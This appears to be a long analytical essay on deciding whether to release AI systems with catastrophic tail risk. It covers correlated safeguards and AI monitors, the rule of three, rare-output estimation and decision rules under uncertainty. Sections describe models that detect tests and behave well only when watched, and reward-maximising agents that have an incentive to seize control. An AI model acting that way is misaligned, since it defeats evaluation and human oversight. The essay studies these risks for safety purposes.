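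When harm spreads by itself, limiting how much there is at the start may not limit the total. Suppose malicious software starts on 100 machines. If each infected machine infects an average of 0.5 others, the outbreak ends at about 200 machines. If each infects two, the outbreak continues until it runs out of vulnerable machines or somebody stops it. Starting on one machine instead of 100 makes the outbreak more likely to die out early, but if it takes off, it grows about as large. The same is true of a pathogen that someone makes with a model's help.

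A limit on users or on requests per day works only while the model runs on machines the developer controls. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can then neither enforce the limit nor recall the copies. Loss of control over an AI system is even harder to limit, because the system may work against attempts to contain it. For all these harms, redesign mostly has to make the first incident less likely.

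Nuclear power shows how much danger such a redesign can leave. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* compares 44 accidents before 1980 with 59 afterwards, each causing more than $20 million in damage. The industry had reformed after Three Mile Island in 1979, and the later accidents were rarer per reactor and had a median cost of $77 million instead of $283 million. But the tail was much fatter, following a Pareto law with an exponent of about 0.55 where it had previously thinned out exponentially. The average damage is $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima is about as bad as an accident can be, and $5.5 billion if the worst case is ten times larger.

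The comparison shows that two decades or more of real improvement produced no visible cap on losses, although the industry's own safety analyses had implied one. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that those analyses predicted losses would become vanishingly rare not far above $1 billion, while the actual record continued as a power law with no apparent cut-off. The comparison does not prove that safer plants caused larger disasters. The industry probably reported more small accidents after 1979, which would lower the median, and 44 accidents are too few to rule out a fat tail that was there all along.

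### Safeguards that fail together

Developers who cannot limit how severe a harm could be often use several safeguards against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests independent, overlapping layers, so that if one fails the others still work, an approach engineers call defence in depth. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail in one case in 10,000 on average.

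Suppose two layers each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats both. The common cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures coincide by chance with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total probability that both layers fail is therefore about 0.00108, or 1 in 925. Adding a third layer with the same weakness improves this only to about 1 in 1,000, whereas three fully independent layers would give 1 in a million.

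The redesigned system in the running example has a catastrophe probability of 0.0001. Two independent layers that each fail 1% of the time would achieve this if every release faced one serious threat. If a tenth of the layers' failures share a cause, the probability rises to more than twice the break-even level and the value of releasing falls from 70 to −126, so the developer could have measured each layer's failure rate correctly and still made the wrong decision.

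Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far this applies to techniques meant to make AI systems behave safely. They pointed out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincided perfectly. They then judged seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developer's goals.

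Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques and found that three of the cheapest share almost all their weaknesses. One rewards a model for answers that human raters like, another replaces the raters with an AI that follows written principles, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so competing companies are unlikely to choose it.

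They stress that their table rests on theoretical judgement, and it records whether a weakness exists without estimating how often it matters. It also covers only training and design, not monitoring, which might fail for different reasons. They find it promising to combine training models to expose each other's errors in debate with directly changing a model's internal representations. The only clear weakness the two methods share would be dangerous generalisation, but nobody yet knows whether they work together.

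A common form of monitoring uses one AI model to check another, but the two may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, so buying a better monitor from a competitor may not solve the problem.

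How often two models agree when both are wrong is an imperfect measure of the danger, because the two-layer calculation depends on how often they are wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It compared forecasts from three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of the models' training data may have included some of the outcomes, which makes these correlations harder to interpret.

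Choosing models that differ more seems to reduce shared failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how different 38 models were by testing how much of one model's text a compression program could reuse in compressing another's. They counted shared mistakes on ten sets of questions, corrected for chance. The pairs that differed most had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs, though still more than chance would produce. The relationship was modest, and was statistically clear on only four of the ten sets taken individually. None of these experiments involved an attacker deliberately searching for an input that defeats every layer.

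### Risk over many releases

A residual risk that looks small for one release can become large over many. If each release carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 1,000 releases is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 = 0.095, or 9.5%.

If each release carries an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 releases is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% over 1,000 releases would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000 per release.

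In an expected-value comparison, the accumulation of expected losses across releases isn't by itself a reason to withhold a system. If one release is worth 70, a thousand are worth 70,000, because the benefits add up too. This doesn't hold for a catastrophe that ends the sequence of releases, since no later benefit can make up for it. Accumulation also matters to a regulator, who has to deal with the total losses, while each developer sees only its own share.

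The 9.5% figure assumes that each release carries an independent risk. If the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a certain kind of model can ever deceive its monitors, either all the releases are exposed to it or none are. The chance of at least one catastrophe could then stay close to 1 in 10,000, but several might happen together. Common causes therefore make layered safeguards less effective, but they also lower the chance of at least one catastrophe across many releases.

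Redesign can also slow the accumulation of risk across releases. If the first release has a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe and each later release has a risk 1% lower than the one before, the risks add up to no more than 1%, however many releases there are. Steady improvement is enough in this case because the size of the catastrophe stays the same, but it may not be enough if each new system can do more damage than the last.

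### The argument that safeguards raise the stakes

Some philosophers go further and argue that safeguards can make matters worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but cannot prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They compare AI safeguards to the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

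1. A safety failure will occur at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safeguards raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, developers should not add safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

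They give no numbers, but a simple model reproduces the result. Suppose AI's capacity for damage grows by 10% a year from a starting value of 1, each year brings a probability h of failure, and the first failure ends all further development. The expected damage is

Σ h(1 − h)^(n−1) × 1.1^n = 1.1h/(1 − 1.1(1 − h)), summing over all years n.

Suppose a system has probability h of failing each year, and a first failure in year t does damage 1.1^t. With h = 0.2, the expected damage from that failure is 1.8. A safeguard that halves h to 0.1 raises the expected damage to 11, and if h falls below about 0.09, it becomes infinite. This happens because the damage has a power-law tail with exponent −ln(1 − h)/ln 1.1. Halving the yearly risk lowers that exponent from 2.3 to 1.1, so in this model a redesign that makes failures rarer also fattens the tail.

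The result depends heavily on the first failure ending development. If development continues regardless and each year brings its own risk, halving h cuts expected damage over ten years from 3.5 to 1.75, as common sense suggests. Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this objection in which a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They accept the example but reply that nobody can be so sure about the later disasters, and that a small early failure might prevent a larger one.

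Withholding systems above a certain level of capability also helps, because it limits how much damage a failure can do. In the model, if developers halt after ten years whatever happens, halving h reduces expected damage from 1.32 to 1.05. This safeguard remains worthwhile if the halt comes within fifteen years, but is harmful if it comes later. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post of *AI safety* makes a related objection, that the central safety measure its critics are calling for is a pause, which the climber example leaves out.

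Cappelen and colleagues sort other replies by the premise they reject. Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows, which the paper gives reasons to doubt. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety requires precision, while even random uses of great power can do a lot of damage. Even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens, the more harm it will do.

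These reasons for doubt are not conclusive. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that *AI Survival Stories*, a related paper by Cappelen and other co-authors, fails to show that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity.

Other critics accept that failure will come but would cap the damage. Cappelen and colleagues expect the same human and technical weaknesses to undermine caps, and note that some harms, such as deaths, are irreversible. But they concede, using a climbing analogy, that handles fixed to the rock, which make climbing safer and also give a falling climber something to grab, could be a great idea. Their objection is therefore strongest against safeguards that make failure less frequent but not less damaging.

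The argument also applies better to a research programme than to a single product. A filter on a finished model does not make that model more powerful, so the third premise fails for the decision about whether to release it. The premise becomes plausible when a good record with one model leads people to build and release a more dangerous one. The natural remedy then is to refuse to build or release the more dangerous model, and there is little reason to remove the filter from the first.

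### What aviation shows

Cappelen and colleagues exempt aircraft maintenance checklists from their argument because the checklists do not obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time. Civil aviation is also the best evidence for the opposing view, that engineers can make a dangerous technology safe by repeatedly redesigning it. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so an already very low rate fell by more than a third. In 2025 there were 38.7 million flights and eight fatal accidents. If people in 1920 had refused to fly until the risk was negligible, they would never have gained the experience that made flying safe.

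This is a powerful argument against withholding a system if its failures, like plane crashes, are limited in size and it is used often enough to measure how frequently it fails. Aircraft accidents fell from 54 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394 because two crashes accounted for more than three quarters of them. A few large crashes can therefore cause most of the deaths, but no crash can kill more people on board than the aircraft carries. Since that limit is several hundred, making crashes rarer is enough. Airlines can also see within a few years whether a change has worked, and investigators can study each failure before the next, though IATA found that only 63% of investigations from 2019 to 2023 produced reports that met international obligations.

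An AI system that gives bad advice to one user at a time could follow a similar path, but one that helps someone start an epidemic could not, because its first failure might be larger than all the failures the developer had learned from. Even aviation's cap on deaths, set by the number of seats, holds only for accidents. On September 11, 2001, hijackers flew airliners into buildings and killed nearly 3,000 people, most of whom were not on board.

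## Why testing rarely shows that a catastrophe has been designed out

Unlike an airline, an AI developer who redesigns a system to prevent a catastrophe usually has no accidents of that kind to count before or after the redesign. A clean record puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. More sophisticated methods can tighten that limit only by adding assumptions, which are hardest to defend for the worst failures.

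### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest risk that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

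For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 3%, and a thousand lower that bound to about 0.3%.

In the running example, the developer should release the redesigned system only if its chance of catastrophe is below 0.00045. Showing this takes about 6,660 trials without a catastrophe. The 0.00045 limit covers everything the system does between release and retirement, so each trial has to be a whole service life. Counting days instead doesn't reduce the testing needed. If a service life is 1,000 days, the daily risk has to be below 0.00000045, and showing that takes about 6.66 million days without a catastrophe, which is again 6,660 service lives.

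Trials realistic enough to count as evidence would also be dangerous. The redesigned system's risk of catastrophe is 0.0001 per service life, which is low enough to release it, but it has only a 51% chance of completing 6,660 service lives without a catastrophe. The developer therefore has to run the trials in a simulation or some other setting that contains the harm, and the result then applies to that setting, not necessarily to real use. Running thousands of copies at once saves time, but copies of one model in similar conditions may all pass or all fail together, so they can provide much less evidence than thousands of independent trials.

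### Ultra-reliable software

Engineers who build flight-control software faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

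The running example's threshold is not much looser. If a service life is one year of continuous operation, 0.00045 is about one failure per 20 million hours. That is within the "ultrareliability" range, which Butler and Finelli (1993) define as starting at one failure per 10 million hours in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. They can rarely afford more than ten copies.

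Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. In test data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times once 130 had.

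Redesigning a system can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. Engineers can be confident in the new version only after it has run for a long time without a failure. A developer who changes a design after 5,000 clean trials can't simply run 1,660 more, because the first 5,000 tested the old design.

Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 16 months. An AI system that makes one narrow kind of decision might qualify, but a general-purpose assistant with millions of users would not. Someone would also still have to judge whether each of the assistant's outputs was harmful.

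### What prior knowledge adds

The rule of three uses only the trial results. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities based on what people already know, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every value of p as equally likely, the average risk after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2). Expected value depends on this average, so the developer needs about 2,220 clean service lives instead of 6,660. Under the same prior, however, a system that has passed n clean trials has only about an even chance of getting through n more.

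A more informative prior can help much more. Suppose the redesign either cut the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 or did nothing.

| Prior probability that the redesign worked | Average risk before testing | Clean service lives needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00019 | none |
| 50% | 0.00055 | about 500 |
| 10% | 0.00091 | about 2,900 |

The developer's initial belief therefore determines most of the answer. That belief must come from other evidence, such as the quality of the engineering or an understanding of how the system works. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with test results raises the reliability engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

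### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers have one advantage with language models that they lack with flight-control software. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers can measure how likely a harmful answer is even when the first answer is safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

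Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in a much larger deployment. They estimate the chance that each test query produces the harmful behaviour and look at how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the probability for the worst query expected among n, they find that roughly

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

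where c and k are positive constants fitted to the ten most dangerous test queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000. The formula then predicts about 1 in 470 for the worst query in 10,000, and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A developer could see this coming without having observed a single harmful answer.

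Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings the figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses were often large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because they understate the risk.

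The largest simulated deployments were no more than a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models receive billions of queries a day. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source, but real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request about belittling someone over their gender raised one model's chance of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

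Sampling enough answers to measure such small probabilities takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues need fewer answers because they use importance sampling, an old statistical technique. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its harmful answers and adjust for how much more readily it produces them. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write as the real model counts as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. However, the method relies on another AI model to recognise harm, and they tested it only on single questions put to models that don't reason at length before answering. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that the estimate can collapse if the unsafe version rarely fails in some way that the real model does.

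The Alignment Research Center, which works on AI alignment theory, wants to estimate the probability of rare failures without finding any examples of them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on three very small models. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and established the true values by running about 4 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

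One method for estimating the probability of a rare output records the activity in the model's last layer, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into over 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output even if no real input did. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated, a weaker condition, so its estimates can be biased.

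Wrongly assuming that events are independent can make a catastrophe seem far less likely than it is. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when 20 features of a model are active together, each of which is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 1 in 10^40. If they have a common cause, as safeguards that fail together may, it could be close to 1%. The group admits that its approach to estimating such risks had not yet beaten importance sampling, and that nobody knows how to build the catastrophe detector it requires. The group's later *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the approach has outperformed random sampling on wide networks, but these had random weights and so had not learned to do anything.

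These methods can still help a developer decide on a release, because they can reveal a failed redesign well before users discover the failure. They are much less useful for showing that a redesign has worked. They estimate how often a model produces a recognisable kind of bad output, and a developer can't test for a kind of catastrophe that nobody has defined.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving in tests as it would in use. Wu and Hilton describe a hard case, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. Good test results are then much weaker evidence of safety.

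Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous in this way and would misbehave whenever it failed to detect that it was being tested. A dangerous model that never detected tests would fail the first one. If it misses one test in 1,000 on average, passing 1,000 tests reduces the chance that the model is dangerous only to 0.37%. If it detects every test, the chance stays at 1% however many tests the model passes.

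Developers have reported that models recognise tests. Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, that the model often identified artificial scenarios as tests and sometimes said so. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model behaved worse in some tests. Its ordinary test scores therefore made it look somewhat better than it was, though this doesn't show that it was hiding dangerous aims.

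The Alignment Research Center thinks estimating the probability of catastrophe could help detect a model that hides its intentions, because such a model will occasionally make a mistake. Even if that happens too rarely for testers to see, a good enough estimate would be higher for the deceptive model than for a harmless one. This would solve much of the problem, but it depends on estimation methods that don't yet exist for large trained models.

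### When the safety argument is wrong

Developers can also argue for a system's safety from theory, and such arguments can produce far smaller probabilities than any test. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

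A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose the report on the redesigned system puts this at one in a million. Suppose also that the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

which is 500 times the reported figure and above the break-even probability of 0.00045. Releasing the system is worth about 90 according to the report and about −10 after the correction. Making the report's own estimate even smaller would change almost nothing, since nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

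A 1% chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory that put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Two researchers corrected the mistake after the collider had been running for five years. The corrected estimate was lower than the original, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider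 started.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an error in a risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate already close to zero has very little room to be too high. They also answer the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. AI developers can't use this reply for a system if they have already described how it could cause a catastrophe.

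Choosing a value for P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is wrong, is harder. In the example, lowering the estimate from 5% to 4% would bring the total below the break-even probability, but nobody can estimate this risk that precisely. The formula can therefore be used to show when a safety report isn't enough to justify a release, but it usually can't be used to determine the risk.

A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the estimated risk of catastrophe. If it also has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a tenth of the two arguments' errors have a common cause, both are wrong about once in 925 cases, just as with two layers of safeguards. With a 5% risk of catastrophe when both are wrong, the total risk is about 0.000055, and releasing the system is worth about 79. Ord and colleagues praise a later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using three arguments, each covering the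 possibility that the previous one was wrong.

### Prohibiting what nobody can test

Some researchers conclude that nobody should build a system if no test can show that it is safe. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues apply this to long-term planning agents, which choose actions by how well they serve a goal over a long period. The researchers are most concerned about agents that plan much better than people do and that developers train to maximise a reward.

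People can deny an agent its reward, so a capable agent has an incentive to take control from them if it gets the chance. Testing whether it would do so is dangerous if the test gives it a real chance, because it might succeed. If the test doesn't, a capable agent could notice and behave well, so the test may show nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them. This goes further than full withholding, which would let a developer build the agent as long as nobody used it.

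The argument is a strong objection to building such an agent and then letting tests decide whether to release it. But a system isn't dangerous just because it can't be tested. If tests can't change a developer's beliefs, the decision depends on what the developer believed beforehand. In the earlier table, someone who is 90% sure that the redesign worked should release the system without testing it, and someone who is 50% sure should withhold it. The case for prohibition therefore depends mostly on the claim about incentives, which gives a reason, before any testing, to think a bad outcome is likely enough to worry about. That claim applies much less to a system that answers single questions and pursues no long-term goal. Regulators would also need a way to tell when an agent is "sufficiently capable", which may itself require testing.

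### Safety cases as an alternative

A developer might instead present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended a similar approach for software in general. It argued that developers should state exactly what they claim, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

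A safety case can sometimes replace thousands of trials. For the payment agent whose losses can't exceed its account balance, a developer can confirm the limit by examining how payments work, which is more convincing than any amount of testing. Safety cases are most persuasive when, as here, the limit lies outside the model. A case that depends on the model's goals or abilities needs evidence about the model, and much of that evidence comes from the tests whose value is in doubt. A safety case is also an argument that might be wrong, so the formula from Ord and colleagues applies to it in full. Its main advantage is that critics can examine each step and add independent support to the weak ones.

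*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a good safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system. Writing a safety case used to require that understanding, but developers now work under time pressure and can use AI to generate documents that look coherent.

Under one proposal, the people deciding on a release would show that they understand the decision, how they have framed it, the argument for safety, and the system in its setting. One document sets out why their shared understanding is good enough. It must identify any simplifications in the argument, such as treating two safeguards as independent, and explain why they are close enough to the truth for this decision. In a second document, each decision-maker shows that they can explain the case, reason with it,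 predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots, and on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They found that the method could be applied to both, and the problems it exposed led them to change the robotics company's system and its safety case. But they played the roles themselves and never gave the proposed tests of understanding to a real decision-maker, so it isn't clear whether the tests would catch someone who had merely learned the right answers. They also suggest that it would be useful to learn that a very advanced system is impossible to understand. That finding would give a developer a reason to withhold the system if it had no clean record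 long enough to rely on.

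## Decision rules when probabilities are unreliable

Calculating expected value requires a probability for every state of the world, and a developer can rarely defend one for the worst catastrophes. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need only a range of probabilities, or none at all. In the running example, several of these rules lead to withholding the system, whereas expected value leads to redesigning it. But adding one more state to the table, however improbable, reverses some of the answers.

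Let w(c, s) be the payoff of option c in state s, and P(s) the probability of that state. Under expected value, the developer chooses the option with the highest

Σ P(s) w(c, s), summing over all states s.

Releasing the system unchanged scores −100, redesigning it scores 70 and withholding it scores 0. Strictly, the payoffs should be utilities, which measure how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), maximising expected utility is still the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally. Rival theories change the utilities, the probabilities or the way of combining them.

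### Rules that use no probabilities

Under maximin, the developer chooses the option with the highest worst-case payoff. The worst payoffs are −199,900 for the unchanged system, −199,910 for the redesigned one and 0 for withholding, so the developer should withhold. Redesign ranks last because it reduces the benefit by 10 and the worst case remains possible. Making that case ten times rarer does not affect the ranking under maximin.

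The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less gloomy version, which averages the worst and best payoffs:

H(c) = (1 − a) × worst + a × best,

where a is a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses optimism. The redesigned system scores −199,910 + 200,000a, which is better than withholding only if a is above 0.99955. Even then it doesn't win, because the unchanged system scores 10 more at every weight and overtakes withholding at 0.9995. The gap between 0.99955 and 1 is 0.00045, the break-even probability, since the formula uses 1 − a exactly as if it were the chance of the worst case. A developer who cannot defend a probability that precise will have no more success defending an optimism weight.

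Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, also counts missed benefits. The regret of an option in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| State of the world | Release as it is | Redesign and release | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless either way | 0 | 10 | 100 |
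| Catastrophe unless redesigned | 199,990 | 0 | 90 |
| Catastrophe either way | 199,900 | 199,910 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 199,990 | 199,910 | 100 |

Withholding wins easily, because the most a developer can miss by withholding is a benefit of 100.

### Rules that use a range of probabilities

A developer usually knows something about the probabilities, even if it isn't a single number. Daniel Ellsberg's urn example shows that people treat such partial knowledge differently from known odds. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

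In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler set out a rule that does fit them, known as maxmin expected utility. The person choosing has a set of probability distributions, works out each option's expected utility under every one of them, and judges the option by the lowest result:

max over c of min over P in the set of Σ P(s) w(c, s).

They derived the rule from conditions on preferences. One of these, uncertainty aversion, means that hedging between two equally good options is never worse than choosing either one. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow has a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls in the urn.

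Suppose the developer knows only that the probability of the third state, where catastrophe follows even after the redesign, lies between 0.00001 and 0.005. The second state keeps its probability of 0.0009. The redesigned system is then worth between 88 and −910, and the unchanged one between −82 and −1,080. Withholding is worth 0 throughout, so it has the best worst case and the developer should withhold. Only the top of the probability range affects this choice, and redesign would be better if evidence brought the top below 0.00045. This rule therefore works well with clean test records, which provide an upper limit on the risk.

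Judging each option by its lowest expected value may seem too pessimistic. One variant applies Hurwicz's weighting to the lowest and highest expected values. Redesign then beats withholding if the weight on the highest is above 0.912. Another variant combines the lowest expected value with the expected value under the developer's best estimate, weighted by the developer's confidence in that estimate. If the estimate is the original 0.0001, the developer needs to be about 93% confident in it to choose redesign. Both weights are matters of temperament or judgement, but a committee could debate them more easily than it could debate 0.99955.

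The philosopher Isaac Levi started with a more permissive test. An option is acceptable if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Redesign is best when the third state's probability is below 0.00045, and withholding is best above that, so both pass. Releasing the system unchanged is never best. The developer can rule it out without settling the disputed probability, but needs a further rule to choose between the other two. Levi's last step is to compare worst payoffs, which again favors withholding.

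### Limits on disaster and extra weight for bad outcomes

The economist A. D. Roy suggested a safety-first rule in 1952, under which investors minimise the chance of disaster. In the running example, that means withholding the system. In a common later version, the decision-maker sets a limit on the chance of disaster and chooses the option with the highest expected value among those that meet it. The redesigned system meets any limit of 0.0001 or higher, so the developer should release it under such a limit and withhold it under a stricter one, such as 0.00001.

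A limit is easy to announce and audit, but it doesn't depend on the benefits. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to withhold the redesigned system even if it were worth 90 million instead of 90. The developer also still needs a probability to compare with the limit. If the probability ranges from 0.00001 to 0.005, the developer has to decide which end must satisfy the limit.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps precise probabilities but combines them with utilities differently from standard expected utility theory. She motivates it partly with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In the standard theory, no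 assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both choices, but the pattern makes sense if people give more weight to the worse outcomes.

Buchak's formula starts from the worst payoff and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With payoffs w₁ to wₙ in order from worst to best,

REU = w₁ + Σ r(probability of at least wᵢ) × (wᵢ − wᵢ₋₁), summing from i = 2 to n.

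If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has an r, such as r(p) = p², that gives less weight to benefits that arrive only in the luckier cases. The redesigned system has two payoffs, so its value is −199,910 + r(0.9999) × 200,000. That comes to 50 with r(p) = p² and about −10 with r(p) = p⁵. For r(p) = p^k, the value is roughly 90 − 20k, so the developer should withhold the system if k is above 4.5.

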